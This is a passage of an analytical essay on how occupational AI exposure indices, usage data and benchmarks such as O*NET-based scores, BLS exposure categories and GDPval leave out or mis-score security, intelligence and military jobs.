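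*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the related objection that multiplying task share by cost savings, as Acemoglu does, omits the channels through which AI could matter most, such as research and development. Although research is a small part of the economy, the post estimates that using more computing in it could double the rate of productivity growth. A formula that counts only cost savings leaves out both that effect and what happens to a country whose networks stop being safe.

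Pay also leaves out harm because it doesn't count victims' losses. A penetration tester's salary reflects what clients will pay for an authorized attack, not what a hospital would lose if a criminal with the same skills shut it down. Pay can therefore be a poor guide to how much damage an ability can do and how much power it gives whoever controls it.

Military pay is an even weaker guide, because Congress sets it rather than a market. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Defense Department's historic goal has been to match the 70th percentile of pay for comparable civilians. A 2025 review found that enlisted personnel were already at about the 83rd percentile and officers at the 76th. Such comparisons show how much pay is needed to recruit people who could work elsewhere, but they don't measure what an army can do to its enemies. If the country drafted the same soldiers at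 half the pay, their weight would fall from 0.96 to 0.48 percent, though the army would be just as able to fight.

Weighting jobs by importance instead of pay would be hard, though. Losing all network security might eliminate most of a modern economy's output, but so might losing all farming or all electricity. Measured this way, the importance of different jobs adds up to far more than 100 percent, so it can't be used to weight an average.

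## Checking whether the jobs' tasks are described

Even a survey that counted every soldier would supply only the weight of soldiers' work. The measure would still need a score for that work, and most scores start from a list of tasks. Raters judge whether AI could help with each task on the list, or researchers choose tasks from it to test. An occupation without a list gets no score of its own, so the people who build the measure must leave it out or use another job's score.

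### Occupations without task lists

US task lists usually come from O\*NET, whose May 2026 release contains 18,796 tasks, according to its *Data Dictionary* (2026). None of them belongs to a military-specific occupation. According to *Military Officer Special and Tactical Operations Leaders, All Other*, O\*NET collects no data on these occupations and refers readers to the armed services instead.

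For the 19 occupations in group 55, O\*NET gives only a title and a short description. Infantry, for example, operate weapons in ground combat, build and camouflage positions, evaluate terrain, direct supporting fire and sweep for mines. Command and control center specialists monitor surveillance systems, interpret tactical situations and advise their superiors. The entry for supervisors of air crew adds little to the title, and two of the 19 are described only as leftover categories. None of the descriptions mentions breaking into computer networks.

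A researcher could split the infantry description into separate duties and ask raters about each one. But the description doesn't show whether soldiers spend more time maintaining weapons or firing them, so the researcher would have to guess how much weight to give each duty.

O\*NET also collects no data on 74 civilian catch-all categories, such as "computer occupations, all other". This gap is smaller than it looks for computer security, because O\*NET separates nine specific occupations from that category, including penetration testers, and collects data on them. Only people in the category who fit none of the nine have no task list.

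### What the lists for security jobs contain

O\*NET's *Penetration Testers* lists 22 tasks and rates the importance of each out of 100. Documenting the findings of a test comes first, at 96. Other tasks include writing audit reports (90), keeping up with hacking trends (88), updating company policies (73) and preparing presentations about threats (58). Only four clearly involve trying to break in:

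- finding weaknesses by means of penetration tests (94)
- trying to gain access to networks, web applications or computers (84)
- running tests that imitate known attackers (77)
- developing tests that exploit flaws in devices (71).

These four tasks have 19 percent of the importance points, so an AI that could do everything else on the list but never got into a system would score 81 percent on the occupation when tasks are weighted by importance. Most of the reports depend on the break-ins, but raters usually judge tasks one at a time, so they can give AI full marks for documenting findings it could never have obtained.

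O\*NET's task list for intelligence analysts covers police work more than foreign intelligence. Nine of the 20 tasks mention criminals, suspects, gangs or police databases. For example, analysts chart the links between suspects and criminal organizations, and trace the flow of money to groups under investigation. The two tasks closest to foreign intelligence come last: studying codes or foreign languages to translate intelligence, and preparing plans to intercept foreign communications. If O\*NET orders these tasks by importance, as it does for penetration testers, they are the two least important. That may be true for a police analyst, but it is unlikely for an analyst at the NSA.

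Information security analysts are not among the occupations without data, and their duties are easier to describe openly than an intelligence officer's.

### How O\*NET collects its data

O\*NET collects its data mainly by surveying workers. According to its request for approval of the current round of surveys, its contractor starts with a commercial list of about 18 million workplaces. The contractor uses OEWS data to work out which industries employ people in each occupation, then samples workplaces and some of the workers in them. Workers indicate whether each task on a list is relevant to their job, how important it is and how often they do it, on a scale from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more".

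Each worker fills in one of three questionnaires, all with the same questions about tasks. O\*NET aims for 20 responses to each questionnaire and accepts as few as 15. From 2020 to 2022, 39 percent of workplaces took part, and 48 percent of the workers sampled at those workplaces responded.

When workers are hard to find, or the job is too new to have employment data, O\*NET asks experts instead. An expert must have worked in the occupation for at least a year, have five years' experience doing, teaching or supervising the job, and have had some experience with it in the past six months.

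Analysts can also write a task list before any worker has rated it. In 2020, analysts wrote the task statements that the May 2026 database lists for penetration testers, according to *Data sources for Penetration Testers*, a page on My Next Move, O\*NET's careers site. In January 2026 O\*NET still marked the occupation's profile as incomplete. The profile now includes importance ratings. Its percentages are consistent with about 20 respondents, and those for intelligence analysts are consistent with about 23.

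These methods can reach only some of the people who do secret work. The worker survey relies on OEWS, which almost certainly omits CIA and NSA staff. Surveying experts instead can avoid this problem, but the six-month rule excludes most people who have left an intelligence agency, and they might otherwise be the easiest to ask.

Analysts at contractors can take part, and they could probably rate the importance of intercepting foreign communications without revealing anything. But they could hardly suggest a new task whose existence is secret. One intelligence analyst on the careers site Roadtrip Nation describes researching an assigned topic and directing junior analysts, then adds, "I cannot get into the classified portion of my work."

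### How much secrecy hides

Much of the missing work isn't secret, so secrecy doesn't explain all these gaps. Armies publish manuals on how infantry fight, yet O\*NET collects no data on infantry. The *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* also lists customs and border protection officers, airport security screeners and explosives workers among the occupations O\*NET will no longer update from workers or experts. It gives no reason, and the same note covers paperhangers and film projectionists, whose work isn't secret.

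The general duties are public even for cyber and intelligence jobs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes the NICE framework, which divides cybersecurity work into roles and lists their tasks, knowledge and skills. The Defense Department has its own cyber workforce framework, which also covers intelligence and offensive roles.

Cyber Ireland, an Irish industry group, has a profile of one such role, the all-source analyst, who analyzes information from one or more sources and responds to requests for information. The job requires knowledge of network protocols, wireless technology and how targets use the internet. The profile shows that the job exists and roughly what it demands, but role descriptions like this don't show how often an analyst does each task, how much of the job it makes up, or what separates good work from bad.

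Another public source, the Employment and Training Administration's *Military to Civilian Crosswalk*, links job codes in the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Coast Guard to related SOC and O\*NET codes. A researcher can use it to choose a civilian task list for a military job, but it doesn't describe the military job itself. The military jobs that O\*NET matches to intelligence analysts include Hungarian linguists, cyber warfare technicians and directors of maritime operations centers. A measure that used the analysts' score for all of them would rate AI as equally good at translating Hungarian and attacking networks.

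Some military standards of success are public too, but they apply to units. The Army Universal Task List sets out missions for a unit, with measures for grading the result. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank on technology and national security, points out in *AI Impact on the Army Officer Corps* (March 2026) that the list doesn't break down the work of each soldier.

Secrecy therefore hides less about what people do than about how they do it and how well. Raters can form a rough opinion from public duties alone. Testing AI on an analyst's real work also requires realistic source material and a way to tell good assessments from bad ones, which are much harder to get.

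### An attempt to score Army officers

SCSP tried to fill the gap for Army officers. The Army sorts them into 177 specialties but has no standard list of the tasks in each, so SCSP matched specialties to civilian occupations in O\*NET. It judged 81 matches strong, such as Army urologists with civilian urologists, and 50 partial. It found no reasonable match for the other 46. SCSP surveyed officers in two of these, infantry and field artillery, and the remaining 44 have no score.

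The study uses O\*NET's 41 general work activities, such as "getting information" and "scheduling work and activities", instead of its detailed tasks. Workers rate each activity's importance from 1 to 5 and its complexity from 1 to 7. SCSP drops any activity with an average importance below 2 and calculates what it calls the AI impact percentage from the rest:

$$\text{AI impact} = \frac{\sum_{k \in A} 2^{\,m_k - 2}}{\sum_{k} 2^{\,m_k - 2}}$$

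Here *m* is an activity's average importance and *A* is the set of activities that AI would greatly affect. Each extra point of importance doubles an activity's weight. If a job has three activities with importance 4, 3 and 2, their weights are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. If AI would greatly affect only the second, the result is 2/7, or 29 percent.

SCSP reviewed existing AI products and uses to decide which activities belong in *A*. It concluded that AI could affect 23 of the 41 activities, each up to a medium or high level of complexity. An activity counts for a specialty if its average complexity in that specialty is below that level.

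The results range from 25 percent for infantry officers in peacetime to 64.3 percent for family physicians. About 80 percent of the specialties score 40 percent or more. Combat specialties average about 33 percent, while the other groups average between 45 and 50 percent. By the same method, civilian occupations range from 27.6 to 86.9 percent.

The surveys asked some officers about their duties in peacetime and others about their duties in war:

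| Specialty | Peacetime score | Respondents | Wartime score | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry officers | 25% | 11 | 33.3% | 8 |
| Field artillery officers | 33% | 5 | 39.7% | 2 |

SCSP gives two reasons for the higher wartime scores. First, activities that AI affects become more important in war. For example, the weight of "getting information" for infantry officers rises from 3.11 to 6.86. Second, some activities become simpler, because people under fire need plans and orders they can carry out under extreme stress.

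SCSP calls its findings "directional rather than definitive". It acknowledges that O\*NET's activities were designed for civilian jobs and may miss what is distinctive about military work. The samples are small, and recruiting through LinkedIn may have favored people who have civilian jobs or want them. Respondents were unpaid, so those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer. The study also leaves out agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step work on their own), so it probably understates what current systems could affect.

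The samples are small even by O\*NET's standards, since none of the four groups reached its minimum of 15 respondents. With 15 to 25 respondents, O\*NET's averages on a five-point scale typically have a margin of error of about 0.6 points. Under SCSP's formula, an error of that size makes an activity's weight too large or too small by a factor of about 1.5. The wartime increase might therefore reflect only which officers happened to answer which survey.

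A more basic problem is how SCSP decided which activities AI affects. For 12 of the 23 activities, it set AI's reach at 7, the top of the complexity scale. A specialty's average complexity will almost always be below 7, so these activities count as affected by AI however complex the military version is. They include all four activities that SCSP says contribute most to the difference between infantry officers' wartime and peacetime scores.

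The examples behind these judgments come from civilian life. O\*NET's high-complexity example of getting information is studying international tax law, and its example of monitoring surroundings is checking on a patient in critical care. SCSP in effect assumes that an AI that helps with these tasks can also help an officer locate the enemy.

SCSP describes the percentage as a share of officers' daily workload, but its weights come from importance ratings, and the survey didn't measure how long activities take. As SCSP says, AI can "impact" an activity without being able to do it, so these scores are a form of exposure.

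### What a civilian match leaves out

Most of the specialties that SCSP matched are far from combat. By a count of its published list, 71 of the 131 are in medicine, dentistry, veterinary care or other health work, and another 19 are academic posts, mostly at the military academy at West Point. The finding that 80 percent of specialties score at least 40 percent mainly reflects these health and academic jobs, because it counts each specialty once, giving Army orthodontists the same weight as infantry officers.

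For these people the civilian match works well. An Army dermatologist treats the same diseases as a civilian one, and SCSP sensibly recommends that the Army use commercial AI for such jobs instead of building its own. The matches closer to the security group are less convincing:

- Intelligence officers, including strategic intelligence officers, get the score of O\*NET's intelligence analysts, whose task list is largely about crime.
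- Aviation officers get the score of commercial pilots, who do not have to find targets or avoid missiles.
- Officers who handle chemical, biological and nuclear threats get the score of hazardous materials removal workers. SCSP rates this match as strong.
- Bomb disposal officers get the score of explosives workers, one of the occupations that O\*NET no longer updates from workers or experts.

SCSP has no score for cyber warfare officers. Its survey form lists them as an answer choice, but SCSP did not match them to a civilian job or report results for them.

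A civilian match leaves out what makes a military job different. Suppose half of a military pilot's work is the same as an airline pilot's, and the other half is fighting. If AI can do 90 percent of the shared half and none of the rest, its true score is 45 percent, but the match gives it 90 percent. A civilian match might also underrate AI on some activities, if SCSP is right that they become simpler in war.

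The Mack Institute's *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, uses much broader matches. It estimates how much working time generative AI could save across the active-duty military and its civilian staff, leaving out the reserves. It sorts all their jobs into five categories and gives each the gain from a published study of civilian work:

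| Category of military work | Civilian work studied | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Basic office support and operations | Call centers | 14.0% |
| Intermediate office operations | Mid-level writing | 40.0% |
| Technical and specialized roles | Programming | 55.8% |
| Field-based operational work | Physicians' care of patients | 6.5% |
| Administration and knowledge work | Consulting | 25.1% |

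The institute applies each gain to a working year of 2,080 hours and multiplies the result by the number of people in the category. Someone in field operations would save about 135 hours a year.

That figure depends on treating fieldwork as if it were medicine. In the study behind it, physicians took longer per case on average when they used GPT-4, so it doesn't directly measure time saved even for them. The Mack Institute acknowledges this, but expects that fewer errors and more practice with the tools will eventually save time. If it had used the change in time per case, it would have estimated a loss of time for field operations.

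The two estimates also treat physicians in opposite ways. SCSP gives family physicians the highest score of any officers, while the Mack Institute bases its lowest gain on physicians. Both could be right, because SCSP measures how much of a job AI could affect and the Mack Institute estimates how much time AI would save. A measure could reach a very different result depending on which of the two it used for its military scores. Neither group tested AI on a military task.

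## Checking how AI exposure and usage indices treat them

Researchers who need a score for every occupation usually take the scores from a published index. Exposure indices are based on opinions about where AI could help, while usage indices are based on records of what people do with it. Five of the six indices most relevant here build on O\*NET, which has no data on military-specific jobs, so they cannot score infantry or special forces. The sixth uses the international list of occupations, which sorts military personnel by rank.

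### How task ratings become a score

Eloundou and colleagues test whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes at equal quality, which means that the person who receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. Each task gets one of three ratings:

- **E0:** AI fails the test.
- **E1:** A language model alone passes it.
- **E2:** A model alone fails, but someone could build software around it that would pass. The software doesn't have to exist yet.

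The ratings assume a model that is now very old. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), who developed Anthropic's measure of observed use, note in *Labor market impacts of AI* that the model could take in only 2,000 words and had no access to recent facts.

Eloundou and colleagues then add up the ratings within each occupation. O\*NET labels some tasks "core" and others "supplemental", and a core task gets twice the weight *w* of a supplemental one. The weights add up to one. The study reports three totals, which differ only in how they treat E2 tasks:

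$$\alpha = \sum_t w_t\,E1_t \qquad \beta = \sum_t w_t\,(E1_t + 0.5\,E2_t) \qquad \zeta = \sum_t w_t\,(E1_t + E2_t)$$

Here *E1* is 1 if task *t* has that rating and 0 otherwise, and likewise for *E2*. Suppose a penetration tester had only three tasks. Documenting findings and breaking into systems are core, so each weighs 0.4, while preparing presentations is supplemental and weighs 0.2. If raters choose E1 for the two writing tasks and E2 for the break-ins, α is 0.6, β is 0.8 and ζ is 1. The job then looks fully exposed on ζ, the broadest measure, even though a model alone cannot speed up the break-ins that define the job.

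Something similar seems to have happened with information security analysts. Singulariki, a website that compiles public data on occupations, lists their scores from the study as 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. The averages across all occupations, based on human ratings, are 0.14, 0.30 and 0.46. Security analysts score about twice as high as the average job, but roughly 70 percent of their work passes the test only with software that raters in 2023 had to imagine.

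### How reliable the ratings are

The human raters were the study's authors and annotators who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. They knew language models well but mostly lacked experience in the jobs they rated. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that rating the tasks well would require people who do the work or know it in depth.

The raters also judged many activities without seeing which job they belonged to. O\*NET groups similar tasks from different jobs under general descriptions called detailed work activities, and the human raters worked mainly from these. One activity, carrying out financial transactions, covers both casino cashiers, who hand over cash in person, and online merchants, who need only a computer. A detective who gathers facts from a frightened witness could share an activity with someone who gathers them from a database.

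GPT-4 rated every task together with its occupation, which avoids this problem. But its ratings matched the human ones poorly on whether a model alone could help. The two agreed on 81 percent of tasks, but each gave E1 to only about 15 percent, and two raters assigning E1 at random at those rates would agree about 75 percent of the time.

They did much better on whether AI could help at all, with or without extra software, agreeing on 82 percent of tasks when random ratings would agree on about half. The study is therefore better evidence that AI could help a security analyst in some way than that a model alone could help much.

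Averaging makes occupation scores more stable than task scores, but it helps less when an occupation has few tasks. O\*NET lists 12 tasks for security analysts and 22 for penetration testers. The four break-in tasks on the penetration testers' list could all be rated wrongly without making the occupation's average look odd.

The study's version of O\*NET lists 1,016 occupations, including the military-specific ones, which have no tasks to rate. A researcher who sees that number might wrongly assume that the study scored all 1,016.

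*Generative AI and Firm Values*, by Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang, uses GPT-3.5 Turbo to rate O\*NET tasks by the same test, and also gives half weight to tasks that need extra software. A second set of ratings can help catch careless ones, but this set starts from the same task lists and therefore leaves out the same soldiers.

### Scores based on abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans rate the abilities that a job requires, such as understanding written text, reasoning from evidence or lifting heavy objects, rather than its tasks. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, survey respondents judged whether each of 10 AI applications was related to each ability. An occupation's score is the average over its abilities, weighted by their importance to the job.

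With this approach, a researcher could build a rough score for secret work without learning anything classified. An NSA analyst might be unable to describe a task but could still say that the job requires close reading and good reasoning, and the researcher could base the score on that.

This approach is weak because very different jobs can need the same abilities. The highest-rated abilities for information security analysts in O\*NET include understanding speech and writing, noticing problems, and reasoning from general rules or particular facts. Many lawyers and accountants need these abilities too. The list also doesn't distinguish an analyst who protects a network from a criminal who breaks into it, so a high score shows only that AI is related to the general abilities both would use.

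O\*NET has no ability ratings for military-specific jobs either. Switching from tasks to abilities doesn't give infantry a score unless somebody first surveys infantry.

Singulariki's *AI exposure across work* averages the Felten index with the human ratings from Eloundou and colleagues and ranks 950 occupations on the result. The security jobs come out far apart:

| Occupation | Percentile rank for judged exposure |
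|---|---|
| Information security analysts | 83rd |
| Detectives and criminal investigators | 48th |
| Police patrol officers | 37th |
| Security guards | 32nd |

For comparison, software developers are at the 91st percentile and general and operations managers at the 60th. This is roughly the order one would expect from methods that give high scores to reading and writing at a desk.

### The international index

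The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, has its own index, which uses the International Standard Classification of Occupations. Gmyrek charts the 2025 version's results in *Occupational exposure to Generative AI*. Each task has a level of exposure from "very low" to "high", and each occupation falls into one of six categories: "not exposed", "minimal exposure", or one of four gradients of rising exposure.

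The classification's armed forces group has only three detailed occupations: commissioned officers, non-commissioned officers and other ranks. Even an index that scored all three would give an army surgeon and an artillery commander the same score if both were commissioned officers.

Computer security specialists are also hard to find because the classification puts them in a leftover group of database and network professionals. Their score therefore also depends on people who do other work. Police inspectors and detectives have their own code.

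### Scores based on recorded use

Usage indices are based on records of conversations with AI rather than opinions about it. They are therefore better evidence that people find AI useful for a task, but a job's score also depends on who the AI company's customers are.

Massenkoff and McCrory's measure draws on Claude traffic data from August and November 2025. The list in CBS News' *Anthropic is tracking which jobs are most exposed to AI* ranks information security analysts ninth among all occupations, at 49 percent. Computer programmers rank first at 75 percent, so even the top occupation is well below 90 percent on this scale.

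CBS News describes the percentages as based on tasks that AI could speed up or help with. This description is closer to judged exposure than to the observed use Anthropic measured.

The 49 percent is hard to interpret because the measure gives assisted use half the weight of automated use. A security analyst's job would score about 49 percent if Claude's users worked with it on nearly every task but automated none, or if they fully automated half of the work and never used Claude for the rest. The second case would be much stronger evidence on whether AI could replace an analyst.

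In Singulariki's summary of Claude conversations, the most common security task is assessing risks and testing data processing systems, followed by planning safeguards for files and documenting security procedures. Most of this work is defensive, and none of the tasks listed requires breaking into a system that someone else is protecting.

The share of zero scores depends on whether one counts occupations or workers. The website *Which jobs are most exposed to AI?* displays the scores for 756 occupations, of which 411 (54 percent) are zero. Massenkoff and McCrory report that 30 percent of workers are in jobs with no coverage. A zero means only that the job's tasks appeared too rarely in the data.

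The 756 occupations cover 22 of the SOC's 23 major groups. The missing one is almost certainly group 55, military-specific occupations, because the measure depends on O\*NET tasks and O\*NET has none for those jobs.

Massenkoff and McCrory had to choose, among other things, how much use counts as enough and how much more weight to give automation than assistance. They found that occupations rank in nearly the same order under different choices. This supports comparisons between occupations, such as whether security analysts use AI more than cooks do. But it doesn't settle whether the analysts' score should be 49 or 70 percent, and a task-share measure needs the level as well as the order.

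Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues describe Microsoft's index in *Working with AI*. They match conversations with the company's Copilot assistant to work activities that many jobs share, then account for how often the AI succeeded and whether it handled at least a moderate part of the activity. Information security analysts score 0.2, at the 74th percentile.

That rank is less impressive than it sounds, since Singulariki also puts athletes at the 74th percentile on Microsoft's index and passenger attendants at the 99th. Jobs like these score well partly because they involve giving people information, which Copilot does for users in every line of work. The index can therefore show that AI handles activities found in security work without showing that it handles them in a security setting.

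Both companies match conversations to occupations by content, without observing who is doing the job. The bureau cautions that this doesn't show whether workers in an occupation used AI at work. A crime novelist who asks Claude to chart the links between members of a fictional gang could add to the score for intelligence analysts.

### The bureau's exposure categories

On August 27, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* introduced categories that combine five of these indices. These categories are likely to become a common reference because they come from the government and cover all 831 detailed occupations in the projections.

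| Source | What it scores | Basis for the score | Date of the AI data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Abilities | Survey respondents | 2020 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Tasks | Human raters and GPT-4 | 2023 |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | Tasks | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Tasks | Use of Claude | 2025 |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | Work activities | Use of Copilot | Mostly 2024 |

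The bureau takes the median percentile rank of the first three sources as a measure of theoretical exposure, and the median of the last two as a measure of observed use. An algorithm then sorts the occupations into four clusters, labelled low, moderate, high and very high. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that the very high cluster contains 206 occupations, or about a quarter of the total.

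The five sources are not fully independent. Eisfeldt and colleagues use Eloundou and colleagues' rating scale. Massenkoff and McCrory count a task only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as feasible, so they discard the 3 percent of Claude use on tasks rated zero. If the 2023 raters wrongly decided that AI couldn't help with some part of an investigation, no amount of later use would correct Anthropic's score for it.

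#### Which category each security job gets

The bureau's projections leave out active-duty personnel, so the military-specific jobs have no category. Several other members of the security group share one with different occupations:

- **Information security analysts** have their own category. The published scores point to "very high". On observed use they rank near the 99th percentile in Anthropic's data and at the 74th in Microsoft's, for a median of about 86. Their theoretical exposure is also above the 80th percentile on Singulariki's average of two of the three sources.
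- **Penetration testers** get the category of "computer occupations, all other", which is weak evidence about any one job in that group.
- **Detectives and criminal investigators** are near the middle for theoretical exposure, which makes one of the two middle categories more likely than either extreme.
- **Intelligence analysts** share the detectives' category, because the projections don't list them separately.

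Some of the bureau's categories also depend on estimated scores. The bureau had 3,944 of the 4,155 possible scores (five sources for each of 831 occupations) and estimated the other 211. The missing scores affected 75 occupations, which lacked almost three of their five scores on average.

The bureau estimated each missing rank from the occupation's scores in other sources and its major group. This is sensible if jobs in the same group are similar, but riskier for a job whose most important tasks are unusual for its group, as breaking into systems is for a computer job.

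The bureau's account of its method doesn't name the 75 occupations. Information security analysts are unlikely to be among them, since Anthropic, Microsoft and Eloundou and colleagues all score that occupation directly. Detectives are also unlikely to be, since O\*NET has the data needed to score them. The leftover computer category is more likely to be one of the 75 because O\*NET collects no data on it as a whole, although its score could be an average of the scores for the specific occupations inside it.

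If the bureau did estimate some of that category's scores, penetration testers' exposure would partly reflect how much AI helps programmers and other computer workers. The same method could not have produced a sensible score for infantry, because none of the five sources has scores for infantry or any other job in group 55.

#### What the categories cannot register

According to the bureau, the three theoretical sources assume AI no more capable than what was available by mid-2023. Their ratings therefore don't reflect GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on a hacking benchmark, which came three years later. Most of the sources also focus on language and leave out image and video generation.

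Ranks also don't show how much AI has improved overall. If AI became twice as good at every job, every occupation would keep the same rank. Security analysts could fall in rank while AI was getting better at their work, if it improved faster at other jobs.

The sources also treat tasks as independent. The bureau notes that they ignore bottlenecks, where one hard task holds up the rest of a job. If an investigation stalls because nobody can persuade a witness to talk, AI's ability to write the report doesn't mean the work is mostly finished.

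### What the usage records miss

The usage indices also almost certainly miss work done on classified networks, and better task lists wouldn't fix this. Anthropic's data come from Claude.ai and from software that sends requests to its models, and Microsoft's come from Copilot, but intelligence agencies and armed forces keep their classified networks separate from the public internet.

Such work was already going on when Anthropic collected the two months of usage data in Massenkoff and McCrory's measure. In June 2025, before either month, the company announced Claude Gov, a family of models for US national security agencies, and said that agencies operating in classified environments were already using them. An intelligence officer who summarized intercepted messages with Claude Gov that autumn would have added nothing to the measure's score for intelligence analysts.

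Other use probably goes uncounted for commercial reasons. Massenkoff and McCrory refer to "first-party" traffic, meaning requests that customers send directly to Anthropic. That might exclude use by a defense contractor that reaches Claude through another company's cloud service, and it certainly excludes use by one that runs a model with downloadable weights on its own machines.

The size of the gap is hard to estimate because the agencies don't publish their usage. It must be small in a total weighted by jobs or pay, since few people do this work, but it could include most of the work that matters in the security group. The people whose work is closest to spying and warfare are the least likely to show up in the data, while police analysts and corporate security teams can appear because they work on ordinary networks.

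Safeguards lower the scores further. Companies train and configure their public models to refuse some requests for help attacking computer systems, because a model often can't tell a penetration tester with a client's permission from a criminal who claims to have it. Legitimate testers who are refused may switch to another tool or do the work by hand.

Refusals can lower both usage indices. If users give up on a task, it may never reach Anthropic's threshold, and Microsoft's index is unlikely to count a refused request as a success. Safeguards would be among the "other hurdles" that Massenkoff and McCrory say can slow the use of AI, but nobody has measured how much security work safeguards keep out of the data.

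Penetration testers' four break-in tasks carry 19 percent of the occupation's importance points. Suppose that time on the job divides in the same proportions, and that users have fully automated every other task with Claude. The occupation would then score 81 percent whether AI could not break into anything or could break into almost anything but safeguards blocked every request.

A company has more reason to restrict hacking requests as its models get better at hacking. Observed use of AI for hacking could therefore fall while the models' ability grows. In that case, a low score for attack tasks would reflect the company's caution rather than a lack of ability.

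## Checking which jobs occupational benchmarks test

A benchmark can give better evidence of ability than an exposure or usage index, because AI has been given the work and graded on the result. But the evidence covers only the jobs in the benchmark. GDPval, the best-known benchmark of this kind, has no tasks for information security analysts, penetration testers, detectives, intelligence analysts or soldiers. OpenAI excluded these jobs through general rules about sectors, pay and desk work rather than singling them out, and security analysts would have been included if those rules had placed them in a different sector.

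### How OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues describe the selection in enough detail to rebuild most of it:

1. They took the nine sectors that each produced more than 5 percent of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Together these sectors produce about 76 percent of GDP.
2. They took the 831 detailed occupations in the May 2024 OEWS data and removed the "all other" categories, which left 761.
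3. They assigned each occupation to one sector, the one that employs more of its workers than any other.
4. They kept the occupations in which at least 60 percent of the work is digital.
5. In each sector they chose the five remaining occupations with the highest total pay.

GDPval covers 44 occupations, with five from each of eight sectors and four from retail. Retail has only four, presumably because no other digital occupation had retail as its main employer.

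The fourth step needs a list of tasks. GPT-4o labelled each O\*NET task as digital or not, and each task got a weight *u*, the average of three O\*NET ratings after dividing each by its maximum:

$$u_t = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{\text{frequency}_t}{7} + \frac{\text{importance}_t}{5} + \frac{\text{relevance}_t}{100}\right)$$

$$\text{digital share} = \frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{digital}} u_t}{\sum_t u_t}$$

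Suppose a detective had three tasks: writing reports, with a weight of 0.9, interviewing witnesses (0.8) and examining crime scenes (0.7). If only the reports are digital, the digital share is 0.9/2.4, or 37.5 percent. That is too low to pass the test, so OpenAI would exclude the whole occupation, including the reports. Even when an occupation passes, only its computer work is included, because OpenAI also screened out tasks that people don't do mainly on a computer.

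OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), calls the 60 percent threshold a starting point for the first version.

### Where each security job fell out

| Job | What kept it out |
|---|---|
| People in uniform | OEWS doesn't count them |
| CIA and NSA staff | OEWS almost certainly doesn't count them |
| Penetration testers | Removal of "all other" categories |
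| Information security analysts | Total pay |
| Detectives and criminal investigators, including intelligence analysts | Digital share, total pay or both |
| Police officers | Digital share |
| Security guards | Sector, digital share or both |

Some of these are deductions. For example, police officers earned about $53.5 billion in the May 2025 data, far more than any occupation OpenAI chose for the government sector. They must therefore have failed the digital test, although their supervisors passed it.

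Detectives earned about $11.4 billion in the same data. Recreation workers took the fifth and last place in government, with $11.51 billion a year earlier. So even if GPT-4o had labelled every detective task as digital, detectives would probably have ranked just below recreation workers.

Patwardhan and colleagues use penetration testers to explain how they weight tasks when an OEWS occupation combines several O\*NET occupations. Penetration testers and information security engineers both have the task of finding weaknesses through penetration tests, so that task's two weights are added together. But the example comes from "computer occupations, all other", and the paper excludes such categories from its selection, so the benchmark contains no tasks for either job.

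Keeping the category might not have helped them. Its workers earned about $53.2 billion in total in the May 2025 data, enough to rank first in the government or information sector but less than half the total for the fifth-ranked occupation in professional services.

The military is a more awkward omission because the 11.3 percent of GDP that qualified government as a sector includes military pay, while the sector's five occupations come from a pay table that excludes soldiers. Government would have easily passed the 5 percent threshold without defense, which accounts for only about 2 of the 11.3 percentage points. Adding soldiers to the pay table would not have been enough to include infantry or special forces, because OpenAI's digital test needs O\*NET tasks and O\*NET has none for military-specific jobs.

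### How close security analysts came

The benchmark includes private detectives, who earned $2.39 billion in total, but not information security analysts, who earned about ten times as much. Analysts earned $25.3 billion in the May 2025 data and probably a little less in the data OpenAI used. They were left out because of their sector. They were almost certainly assigned to professional services, which includes computer consultancies, and there they competed for a place with software developers, lawyers and accountants.

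The last column below assumes that the analysts passed the digital test, which seems safe for a job done mostly at a computer.

| Sector | Share of GDP | Lowest-paid occupation chosen | Its total pay | Would security analysts have got in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate | 13.8% | Concierges | $1.80 billion | Yes |
| Government | 11.3% | Recreation workers | $11.51 billion | Yes |
| Manufacturing | 10.0% | Mechanical engineers | $31.57 billion | No |
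| Professional services | 8.1% | Project management specialists | $108.77 billion | No |
| Health care | 7.6% | Medical secretaries | $37.87 billion | No |
| Finance and insurance | 7.4% | Financial and investment analysts | $39.67 billion | No |
| Retail | 6.3% | Private detectives | $2.39 billion | Yes |
| Wholesale | 5.8% | Order clerks | $3.86 billion | Yes |
| Information | 5.4% | Film and video editors | Under $4.30 billion | Yes |

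Security analysts would have qualified in five of the nine sectors. In the information sector, they would have ranked first, ahead of producers and directors, who earn $16.60 billion in total. About a third of the 44 chosen occupations earn less in total than security analysts do.

Choosing by sector makes sense because the 44 best-paid digital occupations might have come mostly from a few sectors, which would have made OpenAI's benchmark narrower. But the rule also makes an occupation's inclusion depend on how much others in its sector earn. Security analysts are missing because software developers earn a lot, which has no bearing on whether AI can do security work.

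The same rule could easily have removed private detectives. Statisticians classify detective agencies under administrative and support services, which is not one of the nine sectors. If OpenAI had counted more private detectives in that sector than in retail, GDPval would have no investigators.

### The two jobs that remain

The two remaining occupations near the security group are first-line supervisors of police and detectives, with $17.00 billion in total pay, and private detectives and investigators. Each has 30 tasks in the full benchmark and five in the public set of 220.

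*Joules-to-GDP* gives one example of investigation work from the public set: turning notes from retail investigations into reports. Somebody has already watched the suspect, questioned the staff and written down what they found before the task begins, so the AI's job is to organize those notes.

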